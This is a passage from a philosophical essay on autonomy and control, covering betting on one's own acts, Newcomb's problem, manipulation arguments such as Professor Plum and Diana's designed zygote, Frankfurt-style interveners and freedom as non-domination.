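As long as $C$ is no more than $S$, accepting the bet and walking is at least as good as anything else she can do. So she should be willing to pay up to the full prize, which makes her betting rate for walking 1. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will walk. But Levi also holds that a person can choose only among acts she regards as serious possibilities, so taking the bus is no longer an option. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so she would have only rational options, and the advice to choose rationally would never rule anything out. Levi concludes that she should not have probabilities for her options.

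Rabinowicz replies that the table shows only that she would accept the bet *together with* walking. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, someone who doubts that she will walk has no reason to pay the full prize for a bet on it. Levi answers that the scenario rules out such doubt, because she can simply choose to take the bet and walk. But then the price measures what she can bring about rather than what she expected before the offer.

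Bets can fail to measure degrees of belief in other cases too. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, describes a person who is confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. It would be odd to conclude that this person had no degree of confidence before the bet. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, treat this interference of a bet with the belief it is meant to measure as a general reason not to equate degrees of belief with betting rates.

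Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that avoids the interference. The person agrees to buy or sell the bet at a fixed price $C$, whichever the other party demands, without any idea which it will be. If her probability of walking is $p$ and the prize is $S$, buying is worth $pS-C$ to her and selling is worth $C-pS$. If she judges the arrangement by the worse of the two, she will accept it only when $C=pS$. With $p=0.7$ and a prize of 10, the only acceptable price is 7. Since she may end up on either side, the arrangement gives her no extra reason to walk. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is very rare, so this is hardly a practical way to measure her probability, but it shows that the probability could have a definite connection to bets.

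### What would such probabilities be for?

Spohn has a simpler argument, which does not depend on bets. A person picks the act she likes best, however probable it is, so the probabilities she assigns to her acts play no part in her choice. The philosopher James Joyce agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he finds another use for these probabilities. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes his model, in which deciding involves changing your beliefs about what you will decide. These beliefs are self-fulfilling. If a person becomes sure that she will decide to walk, her decision is settled, so the belief supplies its own evidence. While deciding, she may therefore ignore the fact that she has taken the bus every day for a year. Joyce calls this *evidential autonomy*.

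Probabilities for one's own acts also help to describe indecision. In a well-known puzzle, a traveller believes that Death has predicted which city he will go to, Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting for him there. The more he leans towards Damascus, the more likely it seems that Death is there, and the better Aleppo looks. Once he leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better. Hájek points to models of deliberation by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius that consist largely of such shifts in probability.

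Hájek also objects that Spohn and Levi's thesis affects beliefs about much more than one's own acts. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife's worrying either. And if he had both probabilities last week, he loses them when he starts to deliberate, although he has learned nothing new.

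Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. In their example, a detective named Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still working out what it means. Until she finishes, it would be misleading to report her confidence as 75% or any other number. This example makes the gaps less strange, but Marple has new evidence, which the holidaymaker may lack.

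Liu and Price therefore add an argument from *transparency*. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining normally thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. Similarly, suppose a landlady asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. He can normally answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast, which is also how he answers the first. Liu and Price think that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is mostly about words, since Joyce classifies as beliefs what others would call intentions.

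Liu and Price also accept that a phone in the guest's pocket could predict his order while he was still making up his mind. The thesis therefore limits at most how the person deciding can think about her own choice, and does not make anyone unpredictable to others. It also does not distinguish agents who govern themselves from agents under someone else's control. A bank clerk deciding whether to hand the money to an armed robber deliberates in the same way as the guest. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, accounts like Joyce's have the advantage of needing only ordinary beliefs to explain why people seem free to themselves. For the same reason, these accounts cannot show that such people are free of anyone else's control.

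### Newcomb's problem with and without the cut

A choice can also be treated as an intervention. An ordinary act is evidence about its causes, such as hunger or habit, but an act treated as an intervention is not. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal graphs, therefore holds that statistics about how people usually act are irrelevant to a decision.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque one. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor has been right about 99% of the people who took only the opaque box and 99% of those who took both.

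Without the cut, her choice is evidence about the prediction. If she takes one box, she can expect

$$0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$

dollars, and if she takes both,

$$0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000=11{,}000$$

so one box looks far better. It would look better even with a predictor who was right only 50.1% of the time.

With the cut, her choice is no evidence about the prediction. Let $q$ be the probability that the opaque box is full, which no longer depends on her choice. Taking one box has an expected value of \$$1{,}000{,}000q$ and taking both has an expected value of \$$(1{,}000{,}000q+1{,}000)$, so taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever $q$ is. *Causal* decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, gives this answer, while *evidential* decision theory gives the answer reached without the cut.

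Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that the two sides may share the same principle of rational choice and differ only over whether the act is an intervention. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that if the predictor is right about nearly everyone, the agent has no reason to think her own choice is cut off from whatever the predictor relied on. Someone who still treats the choice as an intervention can reply that only interventions are genuine choices, and that rules for choosing apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then take both boxes while being confident that she is not really choosing. On this view, predictability rules out free choice, but only because the definition of a genuine choice already excludes predictable ones.

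Levi goes further and denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. If the 99% describes how often people do what the predictor predicted, the chooser needs a probability for the prediction to calculate how likely that prediction is given her choice. But that probability and the 99% together give her a probability for her own act, which Levi forbids. The calculation above avoids this by starting from how often the predictor foresees each choice. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, also defends the problem, arguing that a person deliberating can create evidence about her act that outweighs any earlier correlation.

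### Does the cut guarantee independence?

Stern shows that an agent can treat a choice as an intervention and still not regard it as independent of the past, for example when she has foreknowledge. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, either because she smokes or because of a more dangerous genetic condition. If she decides to smoke, the genetic condition becomes less likely. Her choice is evidence about her baby's genes even if nothing in the past influenced it, because she already knows something about its effects. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, Christopher Hitchcock and Stern have each proposed decision theories that depart from causal decision theory only when the agent has foreknowledge.

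The other exception arises when the agent is unsure of the chances. Stern's example is about weather forecasters, but the same numbers can be applied to Newcomb's problem. Suppose there are two equally credible hypotheses. On the first, the agent has a 0.8 chance of taking one box, and the predictor has a separate 0.8 chance of predicting that she will. On the second, both chances are 0.4. Taking one box is evidence for the first hypothesis, so it raises her probability that the opaque box is full from 0.6 to 0.67, while taking both lowers it to 0.5. Evidential decision theory therefore favours taking one box by about \$166,000, even though her choice doesn't depend on the prediction under either hypothesis.

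To close this gap, Stern suggests that each option must have the same chance immediately before a genuine choice. The agent's choice would then be equally likely on every hypothesis, so it could not be evidence for one over another. Stern calls the idea naive and leaves open whether to accept it. It would be hard to defend as a criterion of autonomy. If an honest person's character made her almost certain to return a lost wallet, returning it would not be a genuine choice.

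### Independence and control

The cut changes what the agent should expect in Newcomb's problem, but not what she can bring about. In both calculations she decides which boxes to take, taking both adds exactly \$1,000, and nothing she does now affects whether the million is there. If a coin toss, rather than the predictor, had determined what was in the opaque box, her choice would be statistically independent of its contents, but she would have the same control over the outcome. If her arm were connected to a machine that tossed its own coin to decide which boxes to take, the act would be independent of everything in the past, but she would have no control over it.

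This also explains why the autonomy measure $A_0$ can give a misleadingly low score. If people choose one box half the time, the 99% accurate prediction shares 0.92 bits of information with the choice. If a researcher counted the prediction as part of the environment, the choice would score at most 0.08 bits, as though the predictor had made the choice. The same error occurred with the monitor displaying a robot's posture.

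The timing of the cut also matters. If the predictor works by examining the agent's policy, then whoever sets that policy before the prediction also controls whether the million is in the box. A policy of taking one box earns \$990,000 on average, and a policy of taking both earns \$11,000. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learning agent for environments that respond to its policy in this way. It prefers the option with the best worst-case result, and they report that it found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. An agent that sets its own policy in advance thus has more control than one that only picks boxes, but if a programmer set the policy, the programmer had that control.

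### Alternatives at the level of the agent

In *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise*, the philosopher Christian List (2014) argues that an agent can have alternatives even if a perfect predictor could foresee its choices. He thinks the opposite view, that an agent has no alternatives if only one future is compatible with the present, confuses two levels of description. Physics describes an animal by the state of every particle, while psychology describes it by what it wants, believes and does. Let $\sigma$ be the function that maps each physical state to an agent-level state. Many physical states map to the same agent-level state, because moving a few molecules does not change what the animal wants.

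Suppose two physical states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both correspond to "hungry at a fork in the path":

$$\sigma(s_1)=\sigma(s_2)=\text{hungry at the fork}$$

Under the laws of physics, $s_1$ leads to the animal going left and $s_2$ leads to it going right. Each physical state has exactly one possible future, but the agent-level state has two. In List's account, an agent can do otherwise at a given time if some possible agent-level history matches the actual one up to that time and then contains a different action. An agent can therefore have alternatives in a deterministic world.

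List argues that the agent-level description determines which options an agent has, because actions and options belong to that description. If so, an agent could have done otherwise even if a physicist had predicted the act with certainty. This is his reply to the objection that the second future only reflects ignorance, since anyone who knew the physical state would know which way the animal was going.

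On this account, however, even a spinning coin has alternatives, because the everyday description "spinning in the air" corresponds to many physical states, some of which lead to heads and some to tails. List can exclude the coin because free will, in List's view, also requires goal-directed agency and control over one's actions. It is harder to exclude the following case by looking for alternatives. Suppose an operator can move a few molecules in the animal's brain, switching it between $s_1$ and $s_2$ without changing anything the animal wants or believes. The animal still has two agent-level futures, but the operator decides which one happens. Whether the animal has alternatives also depends on how detailed the agent-level description is. If the description includes a slight leaning to the left in $s_1$ and to the right in $s_2$, the two states no longer count as the same and the alternatives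 disappear.

### Unpredictability as a criterion

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) treats unpredictability as part of autonomy. A yes-or-no question about a class of systems is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given computer program will ever stop.

Azadi calls a system autonomous if its internal states depend on more than its immediate inputs, its own logic helps generate its actions, and it reads from and writes to its environment. Azadi argues that such a system, if it can achieve arbitrary goals, must be able to run any computer program, using the environment as memory. An algorithm that could always determine whether the system would ever reach a given state could then also determine whether any program would stop. No algorithm can do that, so some questions about the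 system's future are undecidable.

The proof relies on assumptions that are not in the definition. Consider a thermostat that turns the heater on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and leaves it unchanged in between. At 20 degrees its action depends on its memory, and it both measures and changes the room's temperature, so it arguably meets all three conditions. But if the thermostat and its room have a finite number of states, a computer can list them all and answer any question about what the system will do. The unlimited computing power in the proof comes from the extra assumption about arbitrary goals and from a notepad that never fills up. Azadi acknowledges that real systems have finite resources.

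Undecidability also leaves most everyday predictions possible. It rules out a method that works for every starting point over an unlimited future, but running a copy of a program can still show what it will do in its next thousand steps. Azadi argues that for some starting points there is no shortcut, so the copy has to do as much work as the original. Even then, a copy running on a faster computer can finish before the original does.

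A fair coin is harder to predict than any program, because running a copy of it does not help. If unpredictability were enough for autonomy, the coin would be a better example than the foraging animal. A defender can answer that the coin does not meet Azadi's three conditions, but then the conditions exclude it and its unpredictability is irrelevant. Azadi's theorem shows only that autonomy implies undecidability, yet Azadi concludes that unpredictability is "constitutive of what it means to be a truly autonomous agent". Azadi also denies that any AI system can have genuine agency, although a computer with enough memory can run any program. Even in Azadi's view, therefore, undecidability cannot be sufficient for autonomy.

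*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a related claim, that nobody can always predict a free agent, even if they have full information about it and it does not choose at random. An agent that hears the prediction first can defeat it by doing the opposite. But so can a lamp wired to light up whenever the predictor announces "dark" and stay dark whenever the predictor announces "light".

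### Forecasters and operators

An agent can be controlled even if nobody can predict what it will do. Suppose the operator of the remotely operated robot encrypts the orders, so that they look like noise to anyone listening in and only the operator can predict the robot's next task. If the operator also picks each order by tossing a coin, even the operator cannot predict tomorrow's task, but the robot still does whatever it is told.

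Prediction does not require control either. Suppose a woman walks to work when it is dry and takes the bus when it rains, each half the time. Every evening, a friend who has seen a perfect weather forecast writes down in a diary how she will travel the next day. The diary and her journeys share 1 bit of information, just as the operator's orders and the robot's tasks do when there are two equally common orders. Someone has to intervene to tell the cases apart. Changing the robot's order changes its task, but changing "walk" to "bus" in the diary, which the woman never reads, does not stop her from walking.

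Predictability alone is therefore not external control. Someone with power over an agent's circumstances can use predictions to steer her if they know which offers would change her mind. But some agents are predictable because no available offer would change what they do. If the guards know that neither better food nor threats will move the hunger striker, they can be certain that he will refuse his next meal. A prisoner who might give in would be harder to predict but easier to control.

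## Is an agent autonomous if someone else designed its motives?

Suppose the guards can't get the hunger striker to eat with offers of food or threats, but they can change what he wants. Overnight they make him care more about comfort than about his cause. In the morning he weighs his reasons, decides to eat and regards the decision as his own. Threats and offers control an agent by changing its circumstances, but these guards control the striker through his own deliberation, which may work as well as anyone else's.

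Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether an agent's motives are its own. They have also invented manipulators whose victims pass those tests.

### Endorsement, reasons and history

An addict can crave a drug and also wish not to act on the craving. Harry Frankfurt called a wish about which desire to act on a *second-order volition*. According to notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people exercise free will by bringing their will into line with these volitions. An addict who is happy with his craving meets this condition, but an unwilling addict does not, because he acts on a desire he does not want to act on.

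Frankfurt's test concerns only the agent's present state of mind. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), the philosopher Alfred Mele, who opposes such views, quotes Frankfurt's claim that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds that the person's attitudes must fit together fairly well. Careful guards could make the striker meet this condition too, by giving him a love of comfort, approval of that love, and other attitudes to match.

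John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask instead what the agent would do in other situations. Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, summarises their theory. Suppose a woman stays at home. Let $W$ be the set of possible situations in which she decides by the same mental process but has sufficient reason to go out. She must recognise these reasons in a pattern that makes sense to someone who knows her beliefs and values, and she must act on them at least once:

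$$\text{she goes out in } w \text{ for at least one } w\in W$$

The requirement that at least one possible reason would lead the agent to act differently may be too weak. A severe agoraphobe who would leave the house only in a fire meets it, yet hardly seems responsible for missing a daughter's wedding. The requirement may also be too strong, since someone so committed to honesty that no reason would make her lie fails it, as does a hunger striker whom nothing could persuade to eat.

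Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the agent's own. The agent must see herself as someone whose choices have effects and who is a fair target for praise and blame, and must have based this view on evidence. Mele doubts that the origin of this view matters so much. He imagines Phil, who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly give Phil the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny him credit for this just because the surgeons gave him the belief.

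Other theories make the origin of a desire central. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes John Christman's conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

- She did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
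- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman (1993) concedes in his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, that irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done. He also admits that people may judge a desire and its origin differently. For example, someone might love playing the piano but hate her teacher's methods.

Mele's own condition describes a history that an agent must not have. An agent does not act freely if all of the following are true:

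- For years, the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do this kind of thing.
- The agent was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, without the agent's consent or fault, suddenly replaced them with values that make the action attractive.
- As a result, the agent either cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other implanted values.

Mele's main example is an exceptionally kind person who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. The hunger striker is another example, if he was responsible for his commitment. Mele does not require agents to have a history at all. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of values and the ability to give up any of them. If such a being is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does.

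### Professor Plum and the designed zygote

Manipulation arguments start from an agent who meets the usual conditions for free will but seems unfree because of what someone did to him. They then claim that ordinary people in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, are no freer. The arguments concern free will and moral responsibility, but they challenge criteria of self-government in the same way.

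Derk Pereboom tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal advantage. In the radio story, neuroscientists have influenced his reasoning by radio since birth, making selfish reasons weigh more. In the programming story, they programmed him at the start and cannot control him directly afterwards. In the training story, his home and community made him selfish by strict training. In the ordinary story, he grew up normally in a deterministic world and became just as selfish. Pereboom's argument is:

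1. Plum is not responsible for the killing in the radio story.
2. No difference between one story and the next affects his responsibility.
3. Therefore he is not responsible in the ordinary story, and nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

Mele's zygote case moves the manipulation to before the agent's birth. Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, describes it using two men. The goddess Diana knows the state of the universe and its deterministic laws. She assembles a zygote that she has worked out will become Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who, in thirty years, will think it over and decide to steal a certain wallet. Bernie comes into existence in the ordinary way, deliberates just as Ernie does and steals a wallet too. The argument is:

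1. Ernie is not responsible for the theft, because Diana designed him to commit it.
2. The difference between how Ernie's zygote and a normal zygote came to exist does not affect responsibility.
3. Therefore Bernie is not responsible either, and nor is anyone else in a deterministic world.

One way to defend the conclusion is to require that free agents be the *ultimate* sources of their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains that, on this view, nothing independent of the agent may be sufficient for what she does. In a deterministic world, however, the state of things before her birth is always sufficient for her actions.

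Plum can pass Frankfurt's test in every story, since the scientists can make him approve of his selfishness. He also responds to reasons, because he would have acted differently if his selfish reasons had been different. Only the ownership requirement might exclude him, and accounts differ on whether Fischer thinks it does. Usher quotes Fischer as saying in 2004 that Plum has taken responsibility for how he decides, which would make Plum responsible in all four stories. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer proposes that Plum does not own the process by which he decides in the radio story, but is responsible in the programming story.

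The zygote case is harder for historical theories. Mele's condition excludes the kind person who was given a killer's values, but not Ernie, because Diana did not replace any earlier values. The same is true of Plum in the radio and programming stories. Christman's conditions might exclude Ernie if he would object on learning about Diana. But Diana could have designed a man who would reflect rationally on his origins and not object to them.

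Defenders of free will can accept that manipulated agents are free, which Michael McKenna calls the *hard-line* reply, or look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes, which he calls the *soft-line* reply. McKenna warns that whatever difference they find, critics can usually write a new story in which the manipulated agent has the missing feature.

### Which cause is the source?

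In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a soft-line reply, arguing that the manipulator is the *causal source* of a manipulated agent's action, whereas nothing in an ordinary agent's distant past is. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, distinguish two measures in this account. *Reliability* is the range of values to which someone could set the cause and still predict the effect, with the circumstances fixed. *Stability*, which is much like Haavelmo's degree of autonomy, is the range of circumstances in which the relation between cause and effect holds. A cause is the source of an action if no other cause is more reliable or more stable, though several causes can tie.

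In the simplest causal graph, a manipulator $M$ determines motives $D$, which lead to an action $A$:

$$M\to D\to A$$

Let $M$ be whether a designer wants a man to steal a wallet he finds at age thirty, $D$ the man's motives when he finds it, and $A$ whether he steals it. A greedy man steals only if the street is empty, a thrill-seeker steals only if a police officer is watching, and an honest man never steals. Greedy children stay greedy at lenient schools but become honest at strict ones.

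One designer, Diana, foresees the school and the street. She creates whichever child will grow up with a motive that leads to theft in those circumstances. The other designer foresees nothing and always creates a greedy child. A designer who does not want a theft creates a child who will always be honest. The table shows where each possible cause would produce a theft. For the last column, an experimenter makes the man greedy just before he finds the wallet.

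| School and street | Diana wants a theft | Other designer wants a theft | Man is greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, empty | theft | theft | theft |
| Lenient, watched | theft | no theft | no theft |
| Strict, empty | theft | no theft | theft |
| Strict, watched | theft | no theft | no theft |
| Situations in which the relation holds | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Suppose the school was in fact lenient and the street is empty. Both designers then produce a greedy man who steals the wallet. Changing either the designer's wishes or the man's motives would have prevented the theft, so we treat the two causes as equally reliable. The source is $M$ in Diana's case, because her wish is more stable than the man's greed, and $D$ in the other case, because that designer's wish is less stable than the greed.

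Deery and Nahmias compare Ernie and Bernie in the same way. An exciting phone call from his sister would distract Bernie from the wallet. Diana would foresee such a call to Ernie and arrange for him to turn off his phone beforehand. The state of the universe thirty years earlier also leads to Bernie's theft, but no one makes such adjustments in his case, so small changes in circumstances would break the connection between that state and the theft.

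### Control as reaching a goal despite obstacles

Usher also bases responsibility on stable causation, which he calls robust, but explains where the stability comes from. In a contrast he borrows from William James, iron filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo finds a way over a wall that separates him from Juliet. Usher calls the ability to reach a goal despite obstacles *teleological control*. In his simulation, a predator that kept turning towards its prey reached it in all twenty runs, although the prey changed direction at random times.

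An agent's degree of control over a result could be the fraction of similar possible situations in which the agent's intention would still bring it about. Someone who shoots a victim in the heart has more control over the death than someone who lets the victim escape through a jungle where one person in ten dies. Usher holds an agent responsible for an action if the action's robust causes go back to the agent's mental states and no further.

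When someone else controls the agent's goals, Usher makes responsibility depend on the difference between the control the agent exerts and the control the manipulator exerts over the agent. Suppose Plum would succeed in killing White in 90% of similar situations, and the scientists could make him want to kill White in 60%. Taken literally, the difference is 0.3, compared with 0.9 if nobody had manipulated Plum. But an unmanipulated murderer who would succeed in only 30% of similar situations also scores 0.3. As a measure of autonomy, the difference would therefore not distinguish agents who are bad at carrying out their own aims from agents whose aims are someone else's.

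Usher's account explains why Plum's responsibility might increase gradually from the radio story to the ordinary one. It also suggests a way to distinguish education from indoctrination. Usher expects good education to produce people with varied values and indoctrination to produce people with similar values, because an indoctrinator robustly controls the result.

Usher disagrees with Deery and Nahmias about Diana. He argues that she chose her zygote for one exact course of events, so if it had rained on the day of the theft, she could have done nothing to ensure that Ernie still stole the wallet. He concludes that Ernie is responsible. Tierney and Glick reply that if it had been going to rain, Diana would have known and planned differently.

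Each side is right about a different variable. If $M$ is what Diana wants, her choice of child changes with the circumstances, and the theft occurs in all four situations in the table. If $M$ is her act of creating a child with a tendency to greed, the theft occurs in only one, as it does for the designer who foresees nothing. What Diana wants seems the better variable for deciding whether she controlled the theft, because it explains why this child exists and not another, though her control ends once she has created him.

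Diana's foresight may also be impossible. Deery and Nahmias point out in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that no information travels faster than light. Suppose someone starts a chain of dominoes that should switch on a sign in 500 seconds. Radiation that left the sun at the same moment could disable the sign just before the last domino falls, and nobody on Earth could have known about it at the start. Likewise, a signal from a civilisation thirty light-years away could reach Earth just before the theft and keep Ernie at home watching the news. So even in a deterministic world with our laws of nature, nobody could be certain what he would do.

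This weakens the argument that determinism threatens human free will, but it does not free Ernie from a less powerful designer. To be the source, a cause only has to be more stable than its rivals. If Diana misjudged one of the four situations in the table, her wish would still lead to the theft in three, while the man's greed would lead to it in two. Deery and Nahmias acknowledge that the limit also does not affect manipulators who keep watching and correct their mistakes.

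### A boss and an assassin

Tierney and Glick object that reliability and stability can favour different causes. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the boss's enemy at dinner on a Thursday. They consider the assassin's decision more reliable, because she could have chosen other methods and times, and each choice would predict how the murder happened. The boss's decision is more stable, because it would give the assassin a reason to continue if she caught a cold, and the boss could hire someone else if she failed. Neither decision ranks highest on both measures, so neither would be the source and neither person would be responsible, which is hard to believe.

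The wallet example has the same problem. Diana's wish has two values, theft or no theft, but the man's motives have three: greed, thrill-seeking and honesty. Counting these values would make his motives more reliable than her wish, and there would be no source. Bourrat's *Measuring causal invariance formally* proposes two measures of invariance based on information theory. These could replace the counting, but someone would still have to decide which motives and circumstances to include.

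Tierney and Glick consider several repairs. If doing best on one measure is enough to be a source, both the boss and the assassin are sources. But then Ernie is also a source, because his decision is as reliable as Diana's, so the reply to the manipulation argument fails. If only reliability matters, the boss may escape responsibility. If only stability matters, the assassin escapes responsibility, and a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole may too, because the pothole might have led to a crash in more circumstances than the distraction.

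Tierney and Glick also consider letting sourcehood come in degrees, but Ernie's decision is just as reliable and stable as Bernie's, so both men would get the same score. One could make the scores of all the causes add up to 1, so that Diana's share reduces Ernie's. They reject this because several people can each be fully responsible for the same crime. That objection has less force against a measure of autonomy, because if one person has already settled what another will want, it is hard to see how the second person can have settled it too.

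A defender could reply that the assassin's decision includes her reason for killing, which is that the boss hired her. Her decision is then at least as stable as the boss's, but the boss is no longer a source. Tierney and Glick add that if the causal model is meant to show who acts freely, it is circular to use a theory of free will to decide what belongs in each variable.

The boss and assassin case also shows that the source of an outcome need not control the people who bring it about. The boss may be the best explanation of why the enemy died, but the assassin could have refused the job, and her reasons for accepting it may be entirely her own. A criterion of autonomy should therefore cover the source of her motives as well as the source of the murder.

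### Manipulators and blind causes

Pereboom claims that Plum still seems unfree if a force field that arose by chance, rather than a team of scientists, made him selfish. Deery and Nahmias disagree, because the force field would not have adjusted its effects to ensure that Plum killed. They regard it as an ordinary cause, like the accidents that shape anyone's character. To support their view, they cite experiments on people's judgements about manipulation.

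Stability does not in general distinguish manipulators from blind causes. A random event that gives a child a tendency to greed is as stable as the designer who foresees nothing, because both lead to a theft in one of the four situations. A blind cause can also be very stable. Natural selection would have made animals hungry in almost any environment, so on this measure it might be the source of an animal's looking for food, though not of its going to a particular pool this morning. A breeder who selected for the same appetite would be no more the source of that behavior than natural selection is.

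One reason to treat the cases differently is that only an agent can have aims for someone else. The breeder can breed an animal for a purpose, but natural selection has no purpose. Whether an agent is under external control therefore depends on whether another agent designed its motives. But an agent whose motives have blind causes does not necessarily govern itself. If a brain injury gave the kind person a killer's values overnight, those values would seem no more her own than if a surgeon had implanted them. Mele states his condition in terms of manipulation, but the main reason for it is that she loses values she had worked to acquire, and the injury would cause the same loss.

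Torek suggests another difference. Diana's control does not depend on how Ernie thinks, because if he had deliberated differently, she could have given him other motives that led to the same theft. Torek argues that an ordinary past is not independent of the agent in this way. The best theories of fundamental physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so if Bernie had acted differently, the exact state of the universe before his birth would have been different too.

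Torek compares this link to the past with a link to the future. Which snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf in two weeks may depend on whether Alice leaves for work at eight or a second later. She has no control over the snowflake, but nobody concludes that she has no control over when she leaves. The comparison makes the link to the past look less threatening. However, it doesn't give Bernie control over his past, and it would also apply to a man whose character came from a force field. It therefore gives no reason to think that Bernie is still self-governing if his motives have a blind cause.

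A more practical difference is what happens when the agent tries to change. Suppose Ernie comes to dislike his greed after the theft and gradually overcomes it. If Diana had no plans for him beyond the wallet, nobody will restore his greed, so he is in the same position as a man whose greed came from an accident. But in the radio story, if Plum tried to become less selfish, the scientists could increase the weight of his selfish reasons again.

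## Is an agent autonomous if someone could stop it but does not?

Suppose Plum never tries to become less selfish. The scientists in the radio story then have nothing to correct, and eventually they switch off the transmitter and only watch. They still have a kind of control over him, because they would intervene if he changed, but it may never affect anything he does. Philosophers disagree about whether control of this kind makes a person less free.

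### The intervener who never acts

Most philosophers once took it for granted that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that this principle is false. In one example, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If panic makes him forget his decision, the threat excuses him. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even if the threat would have made him do it anyway. A critic can object that Jones did have an alternative in this case, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

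Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers not to reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. He can predict the decision from, say, a twitch in Jones's face that has always come before one choice and never before the other. If Jones is about to choose what Black wants, Black does nothing. Otherwise he uses hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him choose it. Jones chooses what Black wants without any intervention. He had no alternative, but he chose and acted just as he would have without Black, so Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible.

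An agent can be responsible for an action without controlling it, as *Responsibility and Control* (1982) concludes from Frankfurt's examples. Frankfurt grants that what Jones does "is not up to him". At most, it is up to Jones whether he does it on his own or because of Black.

*Social Power and Negative Freedom* (Carter, 2007) distinguishes the *freedom to act*, which depends on which options other people leave open, from *acting freely*, which depends on how and why the agent takes an option. Jones acts freely, but he is not free to act differently. He therefore counts as autonomous under a criterion based only on where his decision came from, but not under one based on who can decide what he does.

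### The kindly master

Black intends to step in if necessary, but the philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with people who could interfere and have no wish to. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome, where being free meant not having a *dominus*, or master, however gentle.

If freedom is only the absence of interference, the slave of a kindly master has a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that a slave would also become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Pettit and other *republicans* instead define freedom as *non-domination*, where nobody has the capacity to interfere in a person's affairs on an arbitrary basis. *Freedom as independence* (List and Valentini, 2016) proposes a third definition, which drops the condition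 that the interference be arbitrary.

One can write all three as conditions on possible worlds. Let $@$ be the actual world and $N$ a set of nearby worlds, including $@$, that differ in what other people want. Let $C(w)$ be the set of constraints that other people place on the agent's doing a certain thing in world $w$, including any that would take effect only if she tried. Let $C_{\text{arb}}(w)$ contain just the arbitrary ones. The agent is free to do the thing if:

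- *Non-interference*: $C(@)=\varnothing$
- *Non-domination*: $C_{\text{arb}}(w)=\varnothing$ for every $w\in N$
- *Independence*: $C(w)=\varnothing$ for every $w\in N$

*Understanding Freedom as Independence* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) sets out the classification behind these definitions. It includes a fourth category for theories that forbid only arbitrary constraints in the actual world, such as those of Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin.

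These conditions distinguish a captive animal from a wild one, which the viability kernel could not. A captive animal depends on what its keeper wants, so in some nearby worlds the keeper stops feeding it. A drought might starve a wild animal, but this does not count against its autonomy because the worlds in $N$ differ in people's preferences, not in the weather.

| Person and action | Non-interference | Non-domination | Independence |
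|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, doing what Black forbids | unfree | unfree | unfree |
| Slave of a kindly master, taking a nap | free | unfree | unfree |
| Prisoner held under laws that citizens control, leaving | unfree | not unfree | unfree |
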